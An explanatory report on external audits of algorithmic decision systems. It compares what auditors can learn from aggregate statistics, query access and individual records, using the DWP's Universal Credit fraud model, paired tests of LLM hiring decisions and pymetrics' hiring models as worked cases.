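# Black-Box Access and Individual-Level Data in External Audits of Algorithmic Decisions

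## What can an external auditor be shown, and what does each measure of disparity need?

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against a stated criterion, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. Many audits examine systems that score or sort people, such as job applicants, benefit claimants, patients or defendants. A common question is whether the system treats groups differently, for example men and women, or citizens and foreigners. How fully an external auditor can answer it depends on the data available, and organisations differ widely in what they share. Some release a few totals per group, while others release a record for each person that includes the system's inputs, the decision and what happened afterwards.

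The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. A machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and an employee approves or declines the requests it rates as high risk. The employee does not see the risk rating or know that the model picked the case.

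DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness published in July 2025, gives two ratios for each comparison of groups. The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals. Staff then refused the flagged requests from non-UK nationals 0.97 times as often as those from UK nationals, a difference within the range of chance. The model flagged requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests at only 0.58 times the younger group's rate.

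The assessment gives no flag rates or counts for any group, so a reader cannot calculate how often the model flags honest claimants of either nationality. It also covers only age among the protected characteristics, which are attributes, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Universal Credit claimants do not have to answer questions about the other characteristics, and too few flagged claimants had answered them to meet the department's 70% minimum.

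### Who looks from outside, and why organisations hold back

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation they examine, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. A simpler usage, common in the field, counts everyone outside the audited organisation (the auditee) as an external auditor, hired or not. Whether the auditee hires the auditor still matters. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats independence as the main issue, because a conflict of interest may compromise what an audit reports. More independent auditors also tend to have less access. In a table of typical arrangements, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams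 as having full access, trusted third parties as having partial access to the inner workings, and outside researchers and civil society as seeing only inputs and outputs.

Several outside bodies have examined the Advances model, and each saw different material. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to get an earlier, 11-page fairness analysis from February 2024. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, made a site visit and saw classified material. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective, but the IMA cannot publish the details. The finding about nationality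 does not explain the 2.27, because a model can flag one nationality more often without receiving nationality as an input if other features of a claim are correlated with it.

Members of parliament have no more information. In October 2026 one of them asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives no rates and states that the department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The department is testing another model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

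Auditees give several reasons for limiting what auditors can see. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and both companies and public bodies hold personal data that they may not share freely. Privacy concerns are greatest for the data a disparity audit needs, because records that link a person's race or health to a decision about them are sensitive. Security is another reason, since even someone who can only query a model may be able to reconstruct some of its characteristics or extract training data (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

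Disclosing how a fraud detector works also risks gaming, because people who learn what it looks for can change their claims to avoid being flagged. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a government transparency register, marks the model's architecture, datasets and scale of use as withheld under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the exemption for law enforcement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

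Sometimes the auditee has little to show an auditor. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, searches for job candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the agency using about 497,000 records of candidates paired with vacancies, but the vendor had not disclosed its matching and ranking logic to the auditor or the agency. Legal rights of access can overcome some of these obstacles, but by default the auditee decides what the auditor can see.

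### Levels of access

| Access level | What the auditor holds | What the auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Counts or rates per group, which the auditee has computed | Any means of recounting, dividing the groups further or checking single cases |
| Query access | The system's outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses | Real cases and their outcomes, unless the auditor brings them |
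| Records with outputs | One record per person with the system's output, and in the best case also inputs, outcome and group | The system's response to inputs that nobody has yet submitted |
| Records without outputs | One record per person with inputs, outcome and group | The system's decisions, so that the auditor has to build a copy of the model and audit the copy |
| Model internals (white-box access) | Weights and intermediate computations | Real people's outcomes and group membership |
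| Documentation | Descriptions of the design, the data and the developer's own tests | Direct evidence of how the system behaves |

The levels of access in these rows are not cumulative. A statistician with a good file of past claims could work out how often the Advances model stops honest claimants without knowing what kind of model it is, whereas an engineer with every weight of the model but no claims data could not. An auditor can also combine levels, for example by using query access to run a separate file of labelled cases through the system, which produces records that include outputs. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates audits using three of the levels, which are aggregates, records with outputs and records without outputs.

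Access also varies within a level. An auditor may see only a decision, a score, or a logit (the raw number that a model converts into a probability). In the experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditors needed the most queries to reach a verdict on the gap between groups when they saw only decisions, and the fewest when they saw logits.

The literature often sorts access into "black-box" and "white-box" instead, but "black-box" has two meanings. In Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, it means that auditors can only query a system and observe its outputs. Cen and Alur also define it as querying a model on inputs of the auditor's choice, but they then include watching the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to job applicants, where the auditor doesn't choose the inputs. Zaccour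 and colleagues go further and apply the term both to auditors who hold a record for each person and to auditors who hold only a table of totals.

In both meanings, the auditor has not seen how the system computes its output, but may know a lot or a little about the people it was applied to. ProPublica, an American news organisation, carried out a black-box audit with individual-level data in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It obtained individual records, including the scores, through a public records request and could compare the scores with who had reoffended. A reader of the two DWP ratios is also in a black-box position, but has almost no data to work with.

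For group disparities, the distinction that matters is whether the auditor has linked records or only outputs, not whether access is white-box or black-box. An auditor who sees only outputs knows whom the system flagged and which group they belong to. Linked records also let the auditor determine whether a flag would have been right for each person, flagged or not.

### The measures and the data behind them

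Most measures of disparity start from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by what the system decided and by what turned out to be true. For a fraud detector the four cells are:

- true positives (TP): fraudulent requests that the system flagged
- false positives (FP): honest requests that the system flagged
- false negatives (FN): fraudulent requests that the system let through
- true negatives (TN): honest requests that the system let through

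An auditor fills in one matrix per group and compares them. In the table below, A and B are the two groups, and "positive" means flagged.

| Measure | Formula | Data fields |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | (share of A flagged) − (share of B flagged) | Decision, group |
| Impact ratio | selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group | Decision, group |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | Decision, group, outcome (including for people not flagged) |
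| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Decision, group, outcome (including for people not flagged) |
| Average odds difference | ½ × [(FPR of A − FPR of B) + (TPR of A − TPR of B)] | The same as for TPR and FPR |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Group, and outcome for flagged people only |
| Calibration across groups | at each score s, share of A with the outcome = share of B with the outcome | Score, group, outcome |

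Statistical parity difference, also known as the demographic parity gap, requires the least data because it doesn't use actual outcomes. Goyal and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, which works for both scores and yes-or-no decisions. The impact ratio, which comes from American employment practice, doesn't use actual outcomes either. Galdón-Clavell takes the threshold of 0.80 from 1978 US federal guidelines and treats a lower ratio as a warning sign, not a legal finding. New York City requires impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity in its yearly audits of hiring tools, and an employer can calculate them without knowing how well the people it hired did their jobs.

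The next three measures require the true outcomes for people the system did not flag, which many organisations never collect. Barcelona Activa does not systematically record what happens to candidates after it sends a shortlist to the employer, so an auditor cannot tell, even from half a million records, whether the agency passed over suitable women more often than suitable men. The auditor can still calculate impact ratios, but only for candidates whose gender is recorded, and it is missing from 24% of records.

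Average odds difference can hide disparities because it averages the differences in false positive and true positive rates. Suppose a fraud detector's false positive rate is 10 points higher for group A than for group B, and its true positive rate is 10 points lower. The detector stops a larger share of honest people in A and misses a larger share of fraud, yet the measure is zero because the two differences cancel. An auditor with the full confusion matrices can report both rates, but one who receives only the average can't recover them.

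Error rates compare people with the same actual outcome, whereas calibration compares people with the same score. A score is calibrated across groups if, for example, black and white people with a score of 7 reoffend equally often. For a system that only flags or does not flag, the nearest equivalent is precision, which the department's fairness assessment calls the "true discovery rate". As Vadlamani and colleagues observe, analyses without an agreed criterion can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair to black defendants because their false positive rate was higher, and the developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups.

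### One gap, two explanations

If a system flags 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, the statistical parity difference is 10 percentage points. An auditor who sees only these outputs can learn nothing more about either group as a whole.

The impact ratio uses the same counts, but it depends on which outcome the auditor treats as selection. If selection means not being flagged, the rates are 70% for A and 80% for B, so the ratio is 0.875 and the system clears the 0.80 threshold. If the auditor compares flag rates instead, A's rate is 1.5 times B's, well outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that the DWP applies to its own flag rates.

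Now add outcomes. The table shows two ways of completing the picture, both of which fit the counts of flags exactly.

| | A, first case | B, first case | A, second case | B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases, flagged (TP) | 240 | 120 | 140 | 120 |
| Others, flagged (FP) | 60 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| True cases, not flagged (FN) | 160 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Others, not flagged (TN) | 540 | 720 | 640 | 720 |
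| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 47% | 60% |

In the first case group A contains 400 true cases and group B 200. The system catches 60% of them in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in both groups. The average odds difference is zero. The whole gap in flags comes from the difference in how common the true cases are, and an honest member of A runs the same risk as an honest member of B. (The groups still differ in precision: a flag is right 80% of the time in A and 60% in B.)

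In the second case, both groups contain 200 true cases. The system flags 160 of the 800 honest people in A and 80 of the 800 in B, so an honest person is twice as likely to be flagged in A. The average odds difference is 10 points. Group B and the number of flags in A are the same in both cases.

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell these cases apart, and seeing more outputs would not help. With 300 flags in a group of 1,000 and no information on outcomes, A's false positive rate could be anything from zero to 100%. It is zero if every flagged person is a true case, and 100% if the true cases are exactly the 700 people the system did not flag.

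Separate totals for flags and true cases narrow the range of possible error rates but do not determine them. Suppose the auditor also learns, perhaps from a survey, that each group contains 200 true cases, but not which people they are. At least 100 of the 300 flags in A must then be wrong, and all 300 could be, so the false positive rate is between 12.5% and 37.5%. The same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 25% for B. Because the ranges overlap, the auditor still cannot tell which group's honest members are wrongly flagged at a higher rate. Calculating the exact rates requires linking each person's flag to their outcome. The auditee can do this in its own files and give the auditor the four cells for each group, which are enough to calculate every error rate in the table, but the auditor then has to trust that the auditee linked the records correctly.

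The DWP's two ratios fall between these positions because they include outcomes, but only for flagged requests and only relative to another group. The assessment could still have inferred more from them. If the flagged requests that staff refused were fraudulent and the rest were legitimate, then the share of all requests that were legitimate but flagged was at least 2.27 times as large for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, because their requests were flagged 2.27 times as often and the flags were no more often right. To calculate the ratio of false positive rates, an auditor would also need the proportion of legitimate requests in each group. If a fifth of requests from UK nationals were fraudulent and none from the others were, the ratio would still be about 1.8. A model can therefore have equal precision for both groups and still flag honest foreign claimants much more often. The department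 called the two ratios for nationality inconsistent and said that it would retrain the model to reduce the disparity, though it saw minimal concern of discrimination overall.

Nobody outside the department can tell how heavy the burden on honest claimants is in absolute terms, because a ratio of 2.27 fits flag rates of 0.1% and 0.23% as well as 10% and 22.7%. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told parliament that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, but he did not say how many had been flagged. He added that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of requests is fraudulent. It does send a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, partly to monitor the fraud that the model misses. The DWP assessment reports one pooled result from that sample, that the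 model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random selection. An auditor could estimate both groups' error rates from the individual records behind that figure if the records included nationality and the sampling rates were known.

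## What can an auditor learn from a system's outputs alone?

An auditor with query access can do without the auditee's files. The auditor makes up applicants, submits them to the system and compares the answers for different groups, in four steps:

1. Write test profiles that cover the groups to compare and the other characteristics that might affect the decision.
2. Submit the profiles in random order, so that a change to the system halfway through does not affect one group more than another.
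3. Submit some profiles twice, to see how much the output varies when nothing about the person has changed.
4. Compare the outputs by group, and judge any difference against the variation between the duplicates.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, audited an Italian comparison website for car insurance. They wrote driver profiles with ten attributes, such as birthplace, age and type of car, and submitted 7,680 queries over two weeks in January 2024. When they submitted the same profile twice, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other 98% of the time. When two profiles differed only in whether the driver was born in Milan or Morocco, the quotes were never that close, and the median driver born in Morocco was quoted €125 more. The median difference between men and women was zero. Some profiles also attracted offers from fewer companies,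 which an auditor comparing only prices would miss. Because the researchers worked as outsiders and the site blocked automated requests, they entered some profiles by hand and left out values that an earlier audit had covered.

Auditors of prices often regress price on the protected characteristic and the legitimate rating factors, and use ordinary standard errors to decide whether that characteristic matters. But a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price for the same profile every time. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that whatever the regression fails to explain is then its own approximation error rather than chance, so the standard errors can be too large or too small.

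### Paired tests

A paired test compares a system's outputs for two inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic or a signal of it. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. A CV does not normally state race, so researchers use the name to signal it.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 large language models. For each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model had to output yes or no on whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

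Only the pairs with different answers contribute to the gap in interview rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, choosing the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names had no effect, the 1,396 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never arise by chance. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points, so an audit of one version of a model does not reliably predict the results for the next.

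When two profiles differ only in the name, the name must have caused any difference in the answers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calls this design the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination. The paper also warns that auditors who use a language model to write the test CVs can spoil the comparison, because the model may change how qualified a candidate looks along with the name.

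Signals can also be ambiguous. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions changed, but they acknowledge that a college signals prestige and region as well as race.

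Karvonen and Marks found that several leading models showed almost no gap by race or gender in simple tests with instructions not to discriminate. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A model that passes a paired test in one setting can fail it in another, so an auditor needs to query the employer's whole system, including its instructions and job descriptions, not just the language model.

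### Influence through correlated inputs

A paired test can also miss discrimination that works through proxies. In redlining, American lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postal code, which largely reveals race in a segregated city. An auditor who changes an applicant's race and keeps the address will find no difference in the decision.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a test for this problem. The auditor starts with a file of realistic records and alters the other inputs until nobody can predict the protected characteristic from them. Suppose the characteristic is sex and one of the inputs is income. If the woman at the 60th percentile of women's incomes earns £24,000 and the man at the 60th percentile of men's earns £30,000, the auditor gives both of them £27,000. Income then no longer reveals sex, but everyone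 keeps their rank among people of the same sex, so the variable retains most of its other information. After altering each input this way, the auditor submits the altered records to the unchanged model and compares the outputs with the original ones.

Adler and colleagues measure the effect as a loss of either accuracy or consistency. Calculating accuracy requires the true outcomes, but an auditor can calculate consistency, the share of outputs that stay the same, without them.

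Adler and colleagues tried the method on US census records, with a decision tree that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Shuffling only sex or only race, as an older method does, changed almost none of the predictions. When they also removed traces of the variable from the other inputs, 13% of the predictions changed for sex and 8% for race.

These percentages measure how much the model relies on information about sex or race, but they do not show which group this disadvantages. The method also treats one input at a time, so a combination of inputs may still reveal the characteristic. The auditor also needs a file of plausible profiles that includes the protected characteristic, which strict query access does not provide.

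### Choosing each query from the previous answers

Auditors may have to pay for queries or work within a limit, so it matters which ones they send. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and knows how incomes are distributed in two groups, but does not know the cut-off. To estimate the gap between the groups' approval rates, the auditor can submit an applicant whose income is in the middle of the possible cut-offs, and the lender's decision will rule out half of them. By repeating this, the auditor can find the right one among 1,000 possible cut-offs in ten queries, or stop sooner if all the remaining cut-offs imply nearly the same gap. Comparing approval rates in a random sample would take several hundred queries to get within a few points of the true gap.

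Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, generalised this idea. Their target is the statistical parity difference, which they write as μ, and the auditor wants an estimate within a margin ε of the true value. They assume that the auditor knows two things: the class of models H to which the audited model belongs (for example, all linear classifiers) and the distribution of inputs in each group. Their basic algorithm, for a finite class, runs as follows:

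1. Let V be the set of all models in H.
2. Calculate μ for every model in V. If the highest and lowest values are no more than 2ε apart, stop and report the midpoint.
3. Otherwise, find the query that leaves the least work to do after the less helpful of its two possible answers.
4. Submit that query, remove from V every model that would have answered differently, and return to step 2.

The "work" in step 3 is the number of further queries in the worst case. It is zero once the values of μ are within 2ε of each other, and otherwise

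Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of [ max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x) ].

Yan and Zhang prove that the algorithm uses at most Cost(H) queries and that its estimate is always within ε of the true gap. No other deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. The algorithm also guarantees what they call manipulation-proofness. If the company replaces its model after the audit with another from the same class that produces the same outputs on the auditor's queries, the estimate is still within ε of the new model's gap. A random sample does not guarantee this, because the company can change its decisions on everyone outside the sample.

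Finding the best query in step 3 is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster, randomised version. The auditor guesses a model that fits the answers so far, works out a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, and submits them. If all the answers match the guess, the audit is over. If not, the auditor makes a better guess and repeats the process. In tests on COMPAS records and on data about school pupils, with budgets of 20 to 120 queries, this version always left the narrowest range of possible gaps. Its average error was usually lower than random sampling's, though an existing method for learning the whole model sometimes did better.

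Random sampling takes about 1/ε² queries for any model, and how far an auditor can reduce that number depends on how simple the model is. For a linear classifier whose d inputs are normally distributed within each group, the auditor needs roughly d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller. Yan and Zhang prove that for a very flexible class of models, in some cases no strategy does much better than random sampling.

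Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Audit Me If You Can* that large language models are far too flexible for Yan and Zhang's original method. They use smaller language models as stand-ins for the audited system. In each round they train one stand-in to show the largest gap between groups that fits the system's answers so far and another to show the smallest, then query the cases on which the two disagree most. On a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced across groups. On GPT-4.1-mini, identifying people's professions from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. But their measure compares how well the system ranks true cases above others in each group, so the auditor has to supply cases whose correct answers are known. Yan and Zhang's method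 uses only the system's decisions, and they leave measures such as the average odds difference as an open problem.

Efficient querying can also reveal more of the model than the auditee wants. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that methods like Yan and Zhang's come close to reconstructing the model, which would let an auditor copy it. Their alternative handles more than two groups and learns only how the model treats members of different groups relative to each other. In their experiments, it accurately estimated the gap between groups while several different models still fitted the answers the auditor had received.

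### The case for query access as a minimum

An auditee could offer other material instead of allowing queries, such as the training data, the training code or a description of the model's architecture. Cen and Alur argue that none of these is enough, because none determines which model the organisation ends up using. Developers can train many models on the same data, and the results can differ in accuracy and fairness depending on the learning algorithm, its settings and the starting weights. Many different models can also share the same training code or architecture.

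An audit of a system's training procedure can reveal a bad design choice. Around 2017, Facebook's post ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur suggest that such an audit, done early, might have made the company reconsider. To learn how a system behaves in use, however, an auditor has to examine the trained model.

They consider query access the minimum an auditor should have, for practical reasons. Queries do not disclose the code or training data, so they put fewer trade secrets and less personal data at risk. The auditor can test a system before anyone uses it and try situations that have not yet arisen. The same test also works on a new model if the inputs and outputs keep their format. Queries are also easy to repeat, whereas a similar test of human recruiters would take up their time, and they could misreport how they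 normally decide. This last advantage depends on the auditor querying the same model that the public faces.

The argument works better against training material than against records, because records of past outputs also come from the deployed model and so avoid the uncertainty that Cen and Alur describe. Unlike records, queries let the auditor test new cases, which is most valuable before deployment, when no records exist. How much queries expose also depends on how many the auditor sends and how cleverly they are chosen, as Ajarra and Basu point out in their objection.

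Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended, which matters in much of US law, or whether they followed good practice. A test of average behaviour may not reveal a mistake in a particular case, and it does not in itself give an injured person a remedy. The auditor may also need to know who applies. Cen and Alur doubt that New York City's yearly audits of hiring tools require more than query access, provided the auditor also has the distribution of applicants.

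### The auditor's inputs and the people served

A query audit measures the gap between groups among the auditor's inputs, which may differ from the gap among real applicants. Suppose a lending system approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, in both group A and group B. If the auditor builds test profiles in which half of each group has a high income, the system will approve 60% of each group. But if 70% of real applicants in A and 30% in B have high incomes, it will approve 68% of A and 52% of B.

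| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, high income | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Approval rate, low income | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Approval rate, test profiles | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Approval rate, real applicants | 68% | 52% | 16 points |

Among real applicants, the rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% in A and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% in B. The impact ratio is 1 on the test profiles but 0.76 on the real applicants, below the 0.8 threshold. More queries of the same kind would only confirm the zero difference between the groups on the test profiles.

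Comparing approval rates can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose a second system approves 80% of high-income applicants and 40% of low-income applicants in A, but only 70% and 30% in B. If 45% of applicants in A and 70% of those in B have high incomes, the system approves 58% of both groups. Approval rates for real applicants then show no gap, but a paired test would show that every applicant in B has a lower chance of approval than someone in A with the same income.

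An auditor who knows the mix of applicants can correct the first result by weighting the test profiles to match that mix. In this example, the auditor needs only the share of high incomes in each group. A real system may use dozens of inputs, and the auditor needs to know how often each combination of inputs occurs in each group, which usually requires a file of real applicants. Yan and Zhang assume the auditor has this knowledge, while Ajarra and Basu give the auditor a pool of real inputs without decisions or outcomes.

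### Which figure answers which question

The zero and the 16 points are both correct, but they answer different questions. The comparison at equal incomes tests whether the lender would have treated an applicant differently had that person belonged to the other group. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the first system shows none. The system still leaves one group with fewer loans, at 52% against 68%. That gap concerns disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group.

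New York City's audits of hiring tools concern disparate impact. The city's rules require data from a tool's actual use and permit test data only when there is too little actual-use data for a statistically significant result. An audit that reported only paired tests would not meet this requirement, however many pairs it included.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a candidate who wants to contest a rejection needs to know which factors produced it, and that selection rates for whole groups do not contain that information. An auditor with query access can resubmit the candidate's application with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes.

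These figures don't establish whether the lender has a good reason to use income. To judge that, a regulator would have to find out how well income predicts repayment and whether it does so equally well in both groups.

### Outcomes and the people who act on a score

An audit that relies on made-up applicants cannot measure error rates, because nobody can observe whether a fictitious borrower repays a loan or a fictitious candidate does the job well. To measure error rates through queries, the auditor has to submit real cases with known outcomes, as Hartmann and colleagues did with labelled comments and biographies.

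A query audit also covers only the system's output, while in many organisations an employee makes the final decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced fairer lists by gender than the automated matching did. More deliberation by the recruiters led to fairer results.

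Staff may correct a biased score or pass it on, and an auditor cannot tell from the score alone which they will do. New York's rules do not specify whether an audit should cover only the hiring tool or the whole process around it. At the DWP, staff decisions partly offset the model's much higher flag rate for older claimants.

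## What do individual records reveal that outputs and totals do not?

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two jobs, with these results:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The total is perfectly balanced, although each job falls well below the 0.8 threshold. An auditor who receives only the bottom row cannot discover this. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither one, if a larger share of one group applies for the more competitive job.

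An auditor with one record per application can recover the upper rows, provided the records name the job. Other fields allow other comparisons:

| Field in each record | What the auditor can work out |
|---|---|
| Job, site or date | Selection rates within each job or site, and changes over time |
| Several characteristics of the person | Rates for combined groups, such as women over 45 |
| An identifier that stays the same across decisions | How often every employer turns down the same person |
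| Stage reached | Where in the process a gap opens |
| Score and outcome | Error rates, and calibration against an outcome that the auditor chooses |
| The system's inputs | Whether similar people get similar decisions |

### Adverse impact job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the two-jobs pattern in records of 4.2 million real applications, which 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores every applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts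 as a recommendation. Employers are unlikely to consider the other applicants, about 42% of the total.

Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), which looks harmless. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results.

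US guidelines, however, apply the threshold to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested every position for adverse impact, the American term for a selection rate substantially below another group's. A position had to meet two conditions:

1. The group's impact ratio is below 0.8.
2. The difference from the most selected group is statistically significant, which means that z is at least 1.96 in size, where z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

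Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is their combined selection rate. In Job 1 above, z is 0.2 ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)], or 2.83, so the job shows adverse impact. With the same selection rates but only 30 applicants from each group, z would be 1.55 and the job would not count as showing adverse impact.

In hundreds of tests, some positions will meet both conditions by chance, so the researchers also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It requires stronger evidence for each position so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the significant results are false positives. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

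| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

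About a quarter of Black applicants' applications (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact against them. This share is larger than the 10.6% of positions that had such an impact because some positions attract far more applications than others, and a disparity is more likely to be statistically significant when there are more applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the positions with adverse impact at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have received a recommendation. For Asian applicants the number is 29,320.

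The uncorrected figures may still matter to a regulator. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, can choose which employers to investigate and does not have to test every position at once.

The records also allowed a breakdown by race and sex together. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the highest selection rate tends to rise when more groups are compared, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

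### What an audit of the source code had found

An earlier audit of pymetrics examined its software much more closely and reached a reassuring conclusion. In summer 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the company tested its models for adverse impact before using them, as it claimed. They examined its source code, seven completed client projects and the full dataset from one of those projects (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021).

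In that test, the company runs each new model on past players who have stated their race and sex, usually more than 10,000, with all groups equally represented. It releases the model only if the lowest group pass rate is at least 0.8 times the highest. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code implemented the test correctly. They tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the training data, and failed. The software let employees release a model without running the test, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

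Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, which arrived before they delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The agreed scope excluded the company's yearly checks on models already in use, and the auditors did not measure how real applicants fared.

Both audits can be right, because a model can reach 0.8 on a balanced set of past players and fall below it among applicants for a particular job, who may play the games differently. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot say whether this explains the positions they found. But the applicants' records let them detect a disparity that an auditor with only the source code could not have measured.

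The researchers worked under an agreement that gave the company 30 days to read a draft and remove confidential information, but no right to veto or edit the findings. They could not pass the data on and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end on 31 December 2025. Anyone who wants to recheck the results therefore has to ask the company for the data again. The researchers worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data.

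### The same applicant at several employers

Each applicant in the pymetrics data has an anonymous identifier, so the researchers could follow about 534,000 people who applied for more than one position. Of those who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, and the models rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, for all ten.

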